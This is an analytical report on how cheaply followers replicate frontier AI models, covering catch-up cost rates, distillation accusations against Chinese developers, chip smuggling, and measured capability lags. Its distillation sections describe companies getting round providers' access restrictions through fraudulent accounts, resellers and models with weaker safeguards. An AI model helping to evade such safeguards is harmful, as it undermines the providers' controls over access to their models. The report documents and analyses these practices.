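Within weeks of R1's release, university researchers said they had reproduced parts of it for the price of a meal or a laptop. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of these efforts, explains that there were so many because DeepSeek had released the weights but not its training data or all the details, so other groups set out to rebuild them in public. Most of the projects apply supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to an existing open-weight model, very often one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

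The best-known examples all work this way. TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, used reinforcement learning to teach a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve a number puzzle, for under $30. Shortly before R1 came out, another Berkeley group built Sky-T1 by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 examples, for less than $450. For s1, a team led from Stanford fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size on 1,000 worked solutions generated by a Google model. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours, which would cost $14 at DeepSeek's rate. On competition mathematics, s1 beat the first version of o1 that OpenAI released but fell well short of R1.

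These results show how little it takes to get a good base model to reason. But the $14 covers only the last step. Alibaba had already paid to train Qwen, and Google had paid for the model that wrote the solutions. DeepSeek's six small models and R1 also built on models that had already been paid for, though in R1's case DeepSeek had paid for the base model itself.

*Buy versus Build an LLM* gives the computing used for two models with 70 billion parameters. Training Apertus from scratch took about 6 million chip-hours. Continuing to train Meta's Llama on text from Southeast Asia, to make a version of Singapore's SEA-LION, took about 76,000 chip-hours, roughly an eightieth as much. Adapting a 9-billion-parameter Google model for the same project took 1,350.

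*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model with 32 billion parameters, is a better guide than the university projects to the cost of building a reasoning model from scratch. Its developers took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s to train the model from start to finish, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. They reported the elapsed time because they thought a single dollar figure hides too much. The 56 days include the several runs that reinforcement learning needs to find good settings, and delays from unstable hardware, which stretched one step from 18 hours to several days. They don't include the research that produced the recipe. A group in early 2025 could therefore turn a free 32-billion-parameter model into a reasoning model for a few hundred dollars, but needed a few million to make such a model itself.

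Which of these prices a scenario should use depends on whether companies keep publishing strong base models. While they do, a newcomer with very little money can get fairly close to the frontier on tasks like mathematics. If they stop, newcomers would have to apply each new reasoning method to a base that falls further behind, and they would need a developer's budget to keep up.

According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several companies built reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less compute than OpenAI had used. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Its estimate for o1, which it calls speculative, is ten times higher and assumes that OpenAI started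 from GPT-4o and added little compute.

### How quickly the price falls

A follower can also save money by waiting. The earlier waiting-time formula started from a follower's budget, and the same relation turned round gives the price after a given delay:

*C(t) = C₀ / aᵗ*

where C₀ is what the first developer paid, t is the number of years since then, and a is the factor by which the cost falls in a year. Seven months is a useful interval for t, because it separates GPT-4o (May 2024) from V3 (December 2024). The table starts with a hypothetical final run of $100 million. It also shows the 130 days between the announcements of o1 and R1.

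| Yearly factor (a) | Source of the factor | After 130 days | After 7 months | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Earlier Epoch AI study of 2012–2023 | $68 million | $53 million | $33 million |
| 4 | Amodei, January 2025 | $61 million | $45 million | $25 million |
| 10 | One author's best guess in a later Epoch AI newsletter | $44 million | $26 million | $10 million |
| 16 | Scher's median | $37 million | $20 million | $6 million |
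| 60 | Scher's weighted average | $23 million | $9 million | $1.7 million |

The two highest factors come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an essay by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher distinguishes two kinds of progress that people often conflate. Frontier progress is how much further a leader can get with the same compute, while catch-up progress is how fast the cost of matching an existing capability falls. He expected catch-up progress to be faster in some respects, because followers know the goal is reachable and can train on data generated by stronger models.

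Scher directly measured how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability was falling. For each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis's index, he looked for models released between 2023 and 2025 that had reached the score with less compute than any model before them, and drew a line through them. At the median score, the compute fell by a factor of 16 a year. An average that gave more weight to the scores he trusted most was 57, which he rounded to 60. He forecast a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true value would lie between 2 and 200.

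Scher's results vary enormously from one score to the next. The compute needed for a score of 50 fell only twofold a year, while the compute needed for 45 appeared to fall about 30,000-fold. Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, argued in the comments that this variation alone showed the method was unreliable. He suspected that Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3 were distorting the results because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, which made the next company to reach the same score look unusually efficient. Scher recalculated without the two models, and the average fell to 44 while the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that he had been wrong about how much the two models mattered, but not that the exact numbers meant much.

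Some of Shah's other objections are harder to answer with a recalculation. Developers of later models may train more specifically for the tests, and the questions may have leaked into the training text. Reasoning models also use more compute per answer, so a follower that saves compute on training this way needs more of it to serve customers. Shah nevertheless agreed that 3 was too low. He predicted that by September 2026 a developer would match DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, a model from September 2025, with about a thirteenth of the compute, which is close to Scher's view. Artificial Analysis has since changed its index, which makes the prediction hard to settle.

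The lower factors measure something slightly different. Amodei's factor of 4 covers hardware and engineering as well as methods. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, compares it with Epoch AI's older estimate and a study of open models' prices, and finds that all three fall between 3 and 4 a year. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Epoch AI's older study covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, before reasoning models existed.

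The factor of 10 comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post that gives its author's own view, not the organisation's. Drawing on the available estimates, whose error bars run from 1.1 to 300, the post estimates a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It calls the evidence shoddy, partly because few developers publish their training compute. Comparing only two models can also give an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of more than 200 million. The more sensible explanation is that Grok 4 used far more compute than it needed.

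R1 is compatible with rapid catch-up progress but is a poor basis for measuring it. By Epoch AI's figures, R1 took a tenth of o1's compute. Over the 130 days between the releases of o1-preview and R1, that implies that the compute needed to match a capability falls by a factor of more than 600 a year. Over the seven months between GPT-4o and V3, the models that supplied most of the compute, it implies a factor of about 50 a year. The first figure is meaningless, and the second is at best suggestive because it depends on a speculative estimate for o1.

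### Turning the rate into a budget

The formula assumes that every follower can use the most efficient known method, but Scher's rates come from the most efficient models at each date, so an average follower will do worse. Some improvements also depend on scale. In experiments that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed about a sixth of the compute of an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP but only about a twenty-sixth at 3 × 10¹⁶. A follower running smaller models would benefit less from such a method than the leader.

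Better data may matter more than better methods. According to the newsletter post that gives the factor of 10, much of what looks like improved software may be companies choosing, cleaning and generating better training text. V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a factor of 10 a year would make its recipe about a million times as efficient, which is hard to credit to design changes alone. If data explains much of the fall in chip-hours, part of the saving is an expense that has moved elsewhere. Surge AI, one of several companies that sell training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue, which a count of chip-hours leaves out. When the data comes from a stronger model, the count also leaves out the compute that went into that model.

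C₀ and C(t) cover only the final training run, so estimating a research budget means dividing C(t) by the share of spending that goes to final runs. Seven months after a $100 million run, a follower that divided its money as MiniMax or Z.ai did would need $200 million to $360 million if costs fall by a factor of 4 a year, $90 million to $160 million at a factor of 16, and $40 million to $75 million at 60. These figures are probably too high for a single model, since those companies made several with their budgets. On the same basis, the leader spent about $1 billion. The follower would therefore spend between a third and a twenty-fifth as much as the leader, depending mostly on how fast costs fall, which nobody has measured well.

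A company with $5 billion for research could pay the leader's price immediately and would wait only for its model to finish training. A company with $50 million that put the same share of its budget into the final run as MiniMax could afford a run of about $11 million. If costs fall 60-fold a year, it could match the $100 million run after about six months. It would wait nine months at 16-fold and about nineteen at Amodei's figure of 4-fold. It could match the run sooner if it found a good enough open-weight model to start from.

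## How much followers rely on the leaders' models and on restricted chips

Besides money, a follower needs examples to learn from, which it can collect from the leader's models, and chips, which for Chinese developers have often meant American designs that US rules restrict. If this access is the main reason Chinese models are close behind, replication is cheap only while the access lasts, and American companies and officials could lengthen the lead by ending it. Ending it would change much less if the main reason is that Chinese developers are good at building models.

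Under the waiting-time formula, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget waits about 10 months to match a capability if the cost of matching it falls 16-fold a year, and about 20 months if it falls 4-fold. As an illustration, assume that distillation, or training on the leaders' outputs, explains the whole difference between those two rates. Stopping it would then add about 10 months to the lag, a large part of the lead in Anthropic's more hopeful scenario for 2028.

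### The accusations since January 2025

OpenAI told the Financial Times in late January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of it. Microsoft's security researchers had noticed in autumn 2024 that people they linked to DeepSeek were taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. None of them published the evidence or gave a figure. Patel and colleagues also thought that some of DeepSeek's training data came from OpenAI's models.

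In February 2026, according to Just Security, OpenAI told the House Select Committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and its answer, with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies had to go through intermediaries that resell access.

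Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers seven Chinese companies and gives much larger numbers. The last column shows each later count divided by the number of days it covers.

| Company | February 2026 disclosure | September 2026 disclosure | Period of the later count | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
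| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | | |

These are the accuser's minimum figures, and they count traffic rather than its effect on a model. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to fine-tune R1, so the 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure would have made up less than a fifth of such a set. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during reinforcement learning, and Alibaba's operators allegedly collected 28 times as many in three months. The traffic is also harder to attribute to individual companies than the table suggests, because Anthropic found that accounts it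 linked to Alibaba were passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi too.

Public accusation doesn't seem to have slowed the collection. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* gives Anthropic's earlier count for Alibaba as 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Even if the later count includes all of those, more than 120 million came in the eight weeks after 5 June, or over two million a day, unless Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

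Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as their own models' work. It says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period. If so, some people who judged Kimi by using Moonshot's service were partly judging Claude. Testers can be sure they are using only Kimi K3 if they download its published weights and run it themselves.

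On 30 September, OpenAI made a more specific accusation of distillation, against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that OpenAI had found related activity across more than 15,000 users, going back to July. OpenAI linked only a core group of these users to Moonshot, which has denied developing its models through distillation.

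In October, *The Information* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, to train their latest models. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* identifies the models as Kimi K3.1 Pro and an update to V4.1-Flash that DeepSeek released on 17 October. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra only six weeks before that update, which is enough time to collect its answers and fine-tune an existing model on them, but hardly enough to build a new one. The report relies on anonymous sources, and nobody has published server logs or training data to support it.

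### What the US government claims about R1

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models since late 2024. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop.

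The advisory is the strongest official claim that R1 depended on American models, but the details published so far support it only weakly. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies say DeepSeek's campaign contributed to the training of V3 and R1 and targeted Claude 3.7, several later Claude models, Gemini 2.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and some variants of GPT-4. All of these except the GPT-4 variants came out after R1, so DeepSeek could have used the newer models only for later updates, which it sold under similar names.

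The agencies' account of Kimi K3 raises a similar question. They say Moonshot trained it partly on data from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released only about five weeks before Moonshot announced K3. Anthropic says in its September report that just one of its distillation cases involved Fable or its more powerful Mythos models, and it attributes that case to Zhipu. The agencies may have had records that Anthropic didn't discuss.

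They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. That data was probably cheap. Ten billion output tokens would cost $250,000 at Claude Opus 4.8's list price of $25 per million, and resellers charge less. If the 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's alleged campaign produced 2,000 tokens each, they would cost about $7.5 million at the same price, more than V3's final training run.

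The larger omission is the research that went into the American models. Scenario writers can leave it out when estimating what a follower pays, but to predict what would happen if the follower lost access to those models, they need to estimate what the follower would spend to produce equally good data itself.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies accused Beijing only of "likely" being aware of the campaigns, not of directing them. None of the six companies answered requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations an attack on China's AI development. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes the Commerce Ministry's view that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use.

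The Chinese complaint about double standards has some basis. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in September 2025 to settle a case in which authors accused it of downloading about 500,000 books from pirate libraries for training. The settlement weakens Anthropic's position as an injured party, but it does not change how much Chinese models gained from Claude.

### DeepSeek's own account

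Nature published the R1 paper in September 2025 after eight outside experts had reviewed it, and released their exchange with DeepSeek's researchers alongside it. In that exchange, the researchers denied the charge that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

DeepSeek concedes that its base model, V3, may have picked up some abilities indirectly from OpenAI's models, because some of the web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by those models. DeepSeek says it didn't add such material on purpose. It also says V3's knowledge ends in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1. Any OpenAI answers in the training data would therefore have come from conventional models.

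Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, told Nature's news service that he couldn't be completely sure R1 hadn't been trained on OpenAI's examples. But he thought DeepSeek hadn't needed them, because other groups had since got strong results from the same recipe. This is the best independent judgement on R1 because it relies on other groups' results rather than on trust in DeepSeek. OpenAI's decision to hide o1's raw reasoning supports the same conclusion, since ordinary customers couldn't collect the part most worth imitating.

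The peer review covers R1 as released in January 2025, so it doesn't clear DeepSeek of later accusations. It also doesn't settle where V3 got its polished conversational style. The University of Virginia commentary *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* concludes that DeepSeek probably distilled a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, because the alternative is to pay people to write and rank large numbers of answers. That argument is about incentives, and it applies more to a pleasant writing style than to the mathematical ability that made R1 famous.

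### How much distillation helps

The clearest public measurement of what a developer gains by copying a stronger model comes from DeepSeek's small models. A Qwen model trained on R1's solutions scored about 26 points higher on the AIME than the same base model trained with reinforcement learning instead. A developer with a decent base model and access to a much better one can evidently gain a great deal. The experiment is weaker evidence about a large developer whose own model is nearly as good as the one it copies.

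Chinese researchers have openly used OpenAI's models to produce training data. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a Romanian account of a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 study from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers chose about 5,000 answers from o1, used a smaller OpenAI model to translate and edit them, and trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. Alibaba researchers reported in 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in several languages.

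Anthropic says its internal research found "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools from fewer exchanges than the companies collected. It hasn't published the size of the gain. In February it claimed that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but its traffic records can't establish a claim about the whole industry. Outsiders can't quantify the effect either, as Just Security acknowledges, because they can't see the collected answers or the training runs.

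Some evidence comes from the Chinese side, though it is mostly second-hand. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who called distillation a shortcut that spares companies from building their own data pipelines, and an article in a state-owned outlet that described it as a "back door" Chinese developers depend on. People in the Chinese industry who spoke to Reuters instead credited better algorithms and model designs. They could all be right, because data for the late stages of training is expensive and easy to copy, but a customer cannot extract a model's design or its first training run from an API.

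Distillation probably explains much of how quickly Chinese developers match a new skill, such as working through a long programming task, but much less of how they build a base model able to learn that skill. By Anthropic's account, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Keeping a system ready to switch that quickly implies that MiniMax found Claude's answers useful.

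### Chips that the rules were meant to keep out

The evidence on chips varies in quality from guilty pleas to anonymous reports.

| Claim | Standing |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on H800 chips | DeepSeek's own statement. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023 |
| High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, bought 10,000 A100 chips in 2021 | Reported by Patel and colleagues. Legal, because the controls began in 2022 |
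| DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H100 chips, which the controls covered from the start | Estimated by Patel and colleagues. Nvidia said in 2025 that its review pointed to lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s |
| DeepSeek trained its latest model, as of May 2026, on banned chips | Alleged by US officials and in press reports that Anthropic cites |
| Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asia | Reported by the Financial Times, according to Anthropic. US export law covered sales, not remote use |
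| A co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others diverted $2.5 billion of servers to China | Charged by US prosecutors |
| The Texas company Hao Global and its owner smuggled H100 and H200 chips | Proven. Both pleaded guilty in October 2025 |

Even the size of DeepSeek's chip stock is uncertain. Patel and colleagues estimate that it had about 50,000 chips, of which only about 10,000 were H800s. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* gives a figure of 50,000 for H800s alone and prices them at $50 million. That is $1,000 each, which can't be right because the chips sold for tens of thousands of dollars. By either count, DeepSeek had far more than the 2,048 chips it used for V3, and nobody has shown that it needed smuggled chips to make V3 or R1.

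For the industry as a whole, smuggling matters more. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled, which would be more than a third of China's AI compute. Court cases confirm only a small part of that. US prosecutors said that Hao Global exported or tried to export chips worth at least $160 million. At about $32,000 per chip with its server, the price implied by Patel and colleagues' figures, that is roughly 5,000 chips, under 1% of Epoch AI's estimate. The Supermicro servers would add about 78,000 if prosecutors prove the whole charge, and the rest of the estimate is inferred.

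Ending the smuggling entirely would cut China's share of world compute from about 8% to about 5%, a factor of 1.6. If compute grows between 3.4 and 5 times a year, the earlier formula for converting a compute ratio into a lag implies that China would fall about four months further behind. That is less than the extra year or so that Anthropic's first scenario requires. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and restricting that access might gain a determined government more. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) treats smuggling, remote access and distillation as ways around the same shortage.

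Chinese chips couldn't quickly replace the lost supply. Huawei's output is only a few per cent of Nvidia's and is growing more slowly. Anthropic attributes this to the shortage of high-bandwidth memory and to China's lack of extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits. According to GMA Network, DeepSeek released a preview of a new model adapted for Huawei's chips in 2026. DeepSeek could still have trained on banned chips, as alleged, since a company can train a model on Nvidia hardware and run it for customers on Huawei's.

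Anthropic argues that chip controls also limit distillation, because developers need compute to train on the answers they collect. They do, but when a follower collects answers through an API, the leader's servers generate them. Generating answers is the part of reinforcement learning that left DeepSeek's own chips mostly idle. A developer short of chips has more reason to distil, so tightening chip controls alone could increase distillation. A scenario that changes its assumptions about either chip access or distillation should revisit the other.

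### What Washington and the companies have done

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation in an April 2026 memo. He also argued that models built this way might not keep their abilities as detection improves (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). RTTNews' *Concerns raised over AI model theft campaigns linked to China* reports that the administration proposed sharing intelligence with American developers, agreeing on good detection practices and finding ways to hold foreign companies accountable. The State Department then told its diplomats to warn other governments about distilled models.

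The distillation accusations mostly concern breaches of the companies' terms of service rather than crimes, and no court has ruled on them. Anthropic asked Congress to clarify that large-scale covert distillation is illegal, which suggests that the existing law is unclear. By May 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill on distillation. The full House had voted 369 to 22 in January for a separate bill that would extend export controls to remote use of chips, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

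In their September advisory, the agencies asked companies to share information about suspicious accounts and to give suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them. SecureWorld doubts that companies can reliably tell a distiller from a large business customer or a team running tests. The Next Web also notes that false positives would leave paying customers with poor answers and no way to know.

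After K3, the White House considered restricting Chinese models. Barring American businesses from running Kimi or Qwen would take some influence and perhaps revenue from their developers, but those developers could still collect answers from the leaders' models and rent chips. The new limits on China's access to advanced chips, which Washington announced in November 2026, affect replication cost more directly.

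The companies' own defences may have had the largest effect so far. Anthropic said in October that its new measures had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%, and that it often banned accounts within two hours of a campaign starting. According to IBTimes UK's sources, this pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI, whose protections they thought were looser. Anthropic had already said that Zhipu's researchers gave up on Claude Fable and turned to an older Claude model and a rival company's best model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

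A follower needs only one strong model with weak protection, so the lead depends on the least careful of the leading companies. Protecting a model also doesn't remove answers that others have already collected from it. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's Claude conversations from data vendors. Policy could still help by getting competitors to adopt similar defences at the same time. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in Chengdu in July that they were willing to act on proven theft, but they regard ordinary distillation as legitimate.

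### Borrowed closeness or home-grown skill

The evidence on R1 better fits the view that DeepSeek developed its abilities itself. R1's recipe worked for others, its reasoning came from a method that needed no examples to imitate, and most of the models on the American agencies' list didn't exist when DeepSeek trained it. The case for borrowing from the leaders is much stronger for the models of 2026, because the alleged traffic is hundreds of times larger and was aimed at the skills in which the leaders were furthest ahead. But a developer that only copied wouldn't have produced ideas that others wanted, and Patel and colleagues expected Western companies to adopt DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately.

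Analysts can't tell whether a model was deliberately distilled from another by looking for familiar phrases in its answers. The University of Virginia commentary suggests distilling several models into new ones and measuring the linguistic traces this leaves. But as DeepSeek's concession about web text shows, a model can also pick up such traces from the internet without deliberate distillation.

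A better test would compare successive models from one developer before and after the leading companies block it from collecting their models' outputs. It would use downloaded weights, so that answers relayed from another model can't affect the result. If the developer has kept close to the leaders by distilling their models, it should fall behind first in the skills that distillers targeted, such as long programming tasks and the use of software tools, while holding its place on general knowledge, which depends more on the base model. In the illustration at the start of this section, its lag would grow by about ten months. If the developer built those skills itself, the lag should barely change.

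Anthropic's defences against distillation began to test how much followers rely on it in 2026, but OpenAI's looser defences spoiled the test, and the November chip limits will make any later slowdown harder to interpret. A cleaner test would need OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to block distillation together, and a comparison with a developer that lost chips but had never relied on distillation. It would also need to cover at least two generations of models, because the first could still use answers collected earlier.

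## How far behind the followers are, and how the 2025 forecasts fared

To tell whether Chinese developers fall further behind after losing access to American models or chips, analysts need to know how far behind they were before. Estimates published in 2026 ranged from less than four months to ten months, and some showed the gap shrinking over the same months in which others showed it growing. The estimates differ mostly because people count different things.

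### Two ways to measure a gap

Analysts can count the time since a leader first reached the follower's present score, or they can subtract the follower's best score from the leader's:

*months behind = today's date − date when a leader first reached the follower's best score*

*points behind = leader's best score today − follower's best score today*

The lag in months and the gap in points can move in opposite directions. Suppose a leader scores 50 on a test in January and 52 in November, and a follower scores 50 in December. The follower is eleven months behind but only two points behind. The next June the leader jumps to 70, and in August the follower reaches 62. Nobody had scored as high as 62 before June, so the follower is now only two months behind, but the gap in points has grown from two to eight.

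| Date | Leader's best | Follower's best | Months behind | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | 52 | 50 | 11 | 2 |
| The following August | 70 | 62 | 2 | 8 |

Real models show the same split. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because its score of 51 on Artificial Analysis's index matched that of GPT-5.4 from March. But Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. A month later Kimi K3 scored 57, below only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By the same rule, K3 was probably a few weeks behind, since Fable 5 was about five weeks old.

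A lag in months also describes the past. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis from the group that runs the WeirdML coding test, calls this the backward-looking gap. When R1 matched o1-preview on several tests in January 2025, it closed gaps that had been open for 4.3 months, but nobody could say then how long DeepSeek would take to match o3, which OpenAI had already announced. Scenario writers usually want this forward-looking number, and they can only estimate it by assuming that the next gap will last about as long as earlier ones.

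### Epoch AI's series

Epoch AI has measured the gap between open and closed models for longest. In 2024 it estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. It now uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025 it found that open models had trailed by an average of three months, or about seven points, since January 2023. In May 2026 it repeated the analysis for the first five months of that year and found a gap of four months, or eight points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

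The 2025 and 2026 gaps can't be compared in points. Epoch AI described the seven-point gap of 2025 as similar to the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but those two models are less than three points apart in the data behind the 2026 estimate. Epoch AI refits the index as results come in, so the size of a point changes from one edition to the next.

To calculate the four-month average, Epoch AI took each day from 1 January to 28 May, found the best open model available, and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it resampled the benchmark results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is lenient toward open models, and the average lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher.

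The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with an index score of 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0) and below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). The strict rule counts from the day the leader moved out of the follower's reach. If GPT-5 led until Gemini 3 Pro arrived on 18 November 2025, K2.6 was five months behind by this rule. Counting from the release of GPT-5, the model K2.6 had matched, gives a lag of more than eight months.

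The same example shows why the date of a measurement matters. By 28 May, K2.6 was more than six months behind on this calculation, only because more time had passed. The lag drops when a follower releases a strong model, then grows by a day every day until the next one. An estimate made in the week of a Chinese release will look better for China than one made three months later.

Epoch AI also compares Chinese models with American ones, whether or not their weights are open. Mint reported in January 2026 that Chinese developers had taken about seven months on average to match a new American release. That is more than twice the three months for open models, although the best open models have been Chinese since DeepSeek-V3. The two figures differ partly because Meta led among open models before V3, when Chinese developers were further behind. When the WeirdML group repeated its analysis with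 only Chinese open models, the gap barely changed for the period since July 2024 but was notably larger before that. The lenient 5% rule probably explains some of the remaining difference.

### What government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, runs its own tests on Chinese models. In an evaluation published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier.

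CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student with ability *θ* and each task as a question with difficulty *δ*, and assumes that

*probability of solving the task = σ(θ − δ)*

where *σ* is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty are the same. CAISI fitted abilities to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and gave equal weight to five subjects. It then converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

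DeepSeek presented V4 as roughly equal to Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The results on individual tests explain how both assessments could be honest.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
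| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

V4 trails GPT-5.5 by an average of four points on the first six tests and 35 points on the last three. Some of this difference arises because the first six are easier. GPT-5.5 averages 92% on them, which leaves little room for a better model to show its advantage. The wider gap on the last three may also mean that DeepSeek prepared for the well-known tests, since the PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 questions aren't public and CAISI assembled the hacking test itself from existing challenges.

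*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. It reports a lag of four to seven months for open models released in 2026, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, which ranged from novice level, for someone with a technical background, to expert level, for someone with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models of February.

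AISI also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and not the strongest hacking model of its time, so V4's lag on this attack was more than seven months. That is closer to CAISI's figure than AISI's headline figure is. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

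UK AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 attempts, K3 never produced the most serious kind of exploit, which allows any code to run on the target, while the leading models succeeded in an average of 20.

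The agencies did not estimate K3's lag in months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes the result as consistent with AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months. But AISI had warned that its estimate didn't predict how soon open models would match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. K3 was weeks behind on a general index and clearly further behind on hacking, the ability that worries governments most.

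### Public tests and private ones

The WeirdML group's analysis compares public and private tests most directly. It uses nine public and eight private benchmarks. For each one it sets thresholds, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each threshold. This produced about 110 measurements. The current lag was four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private tests.

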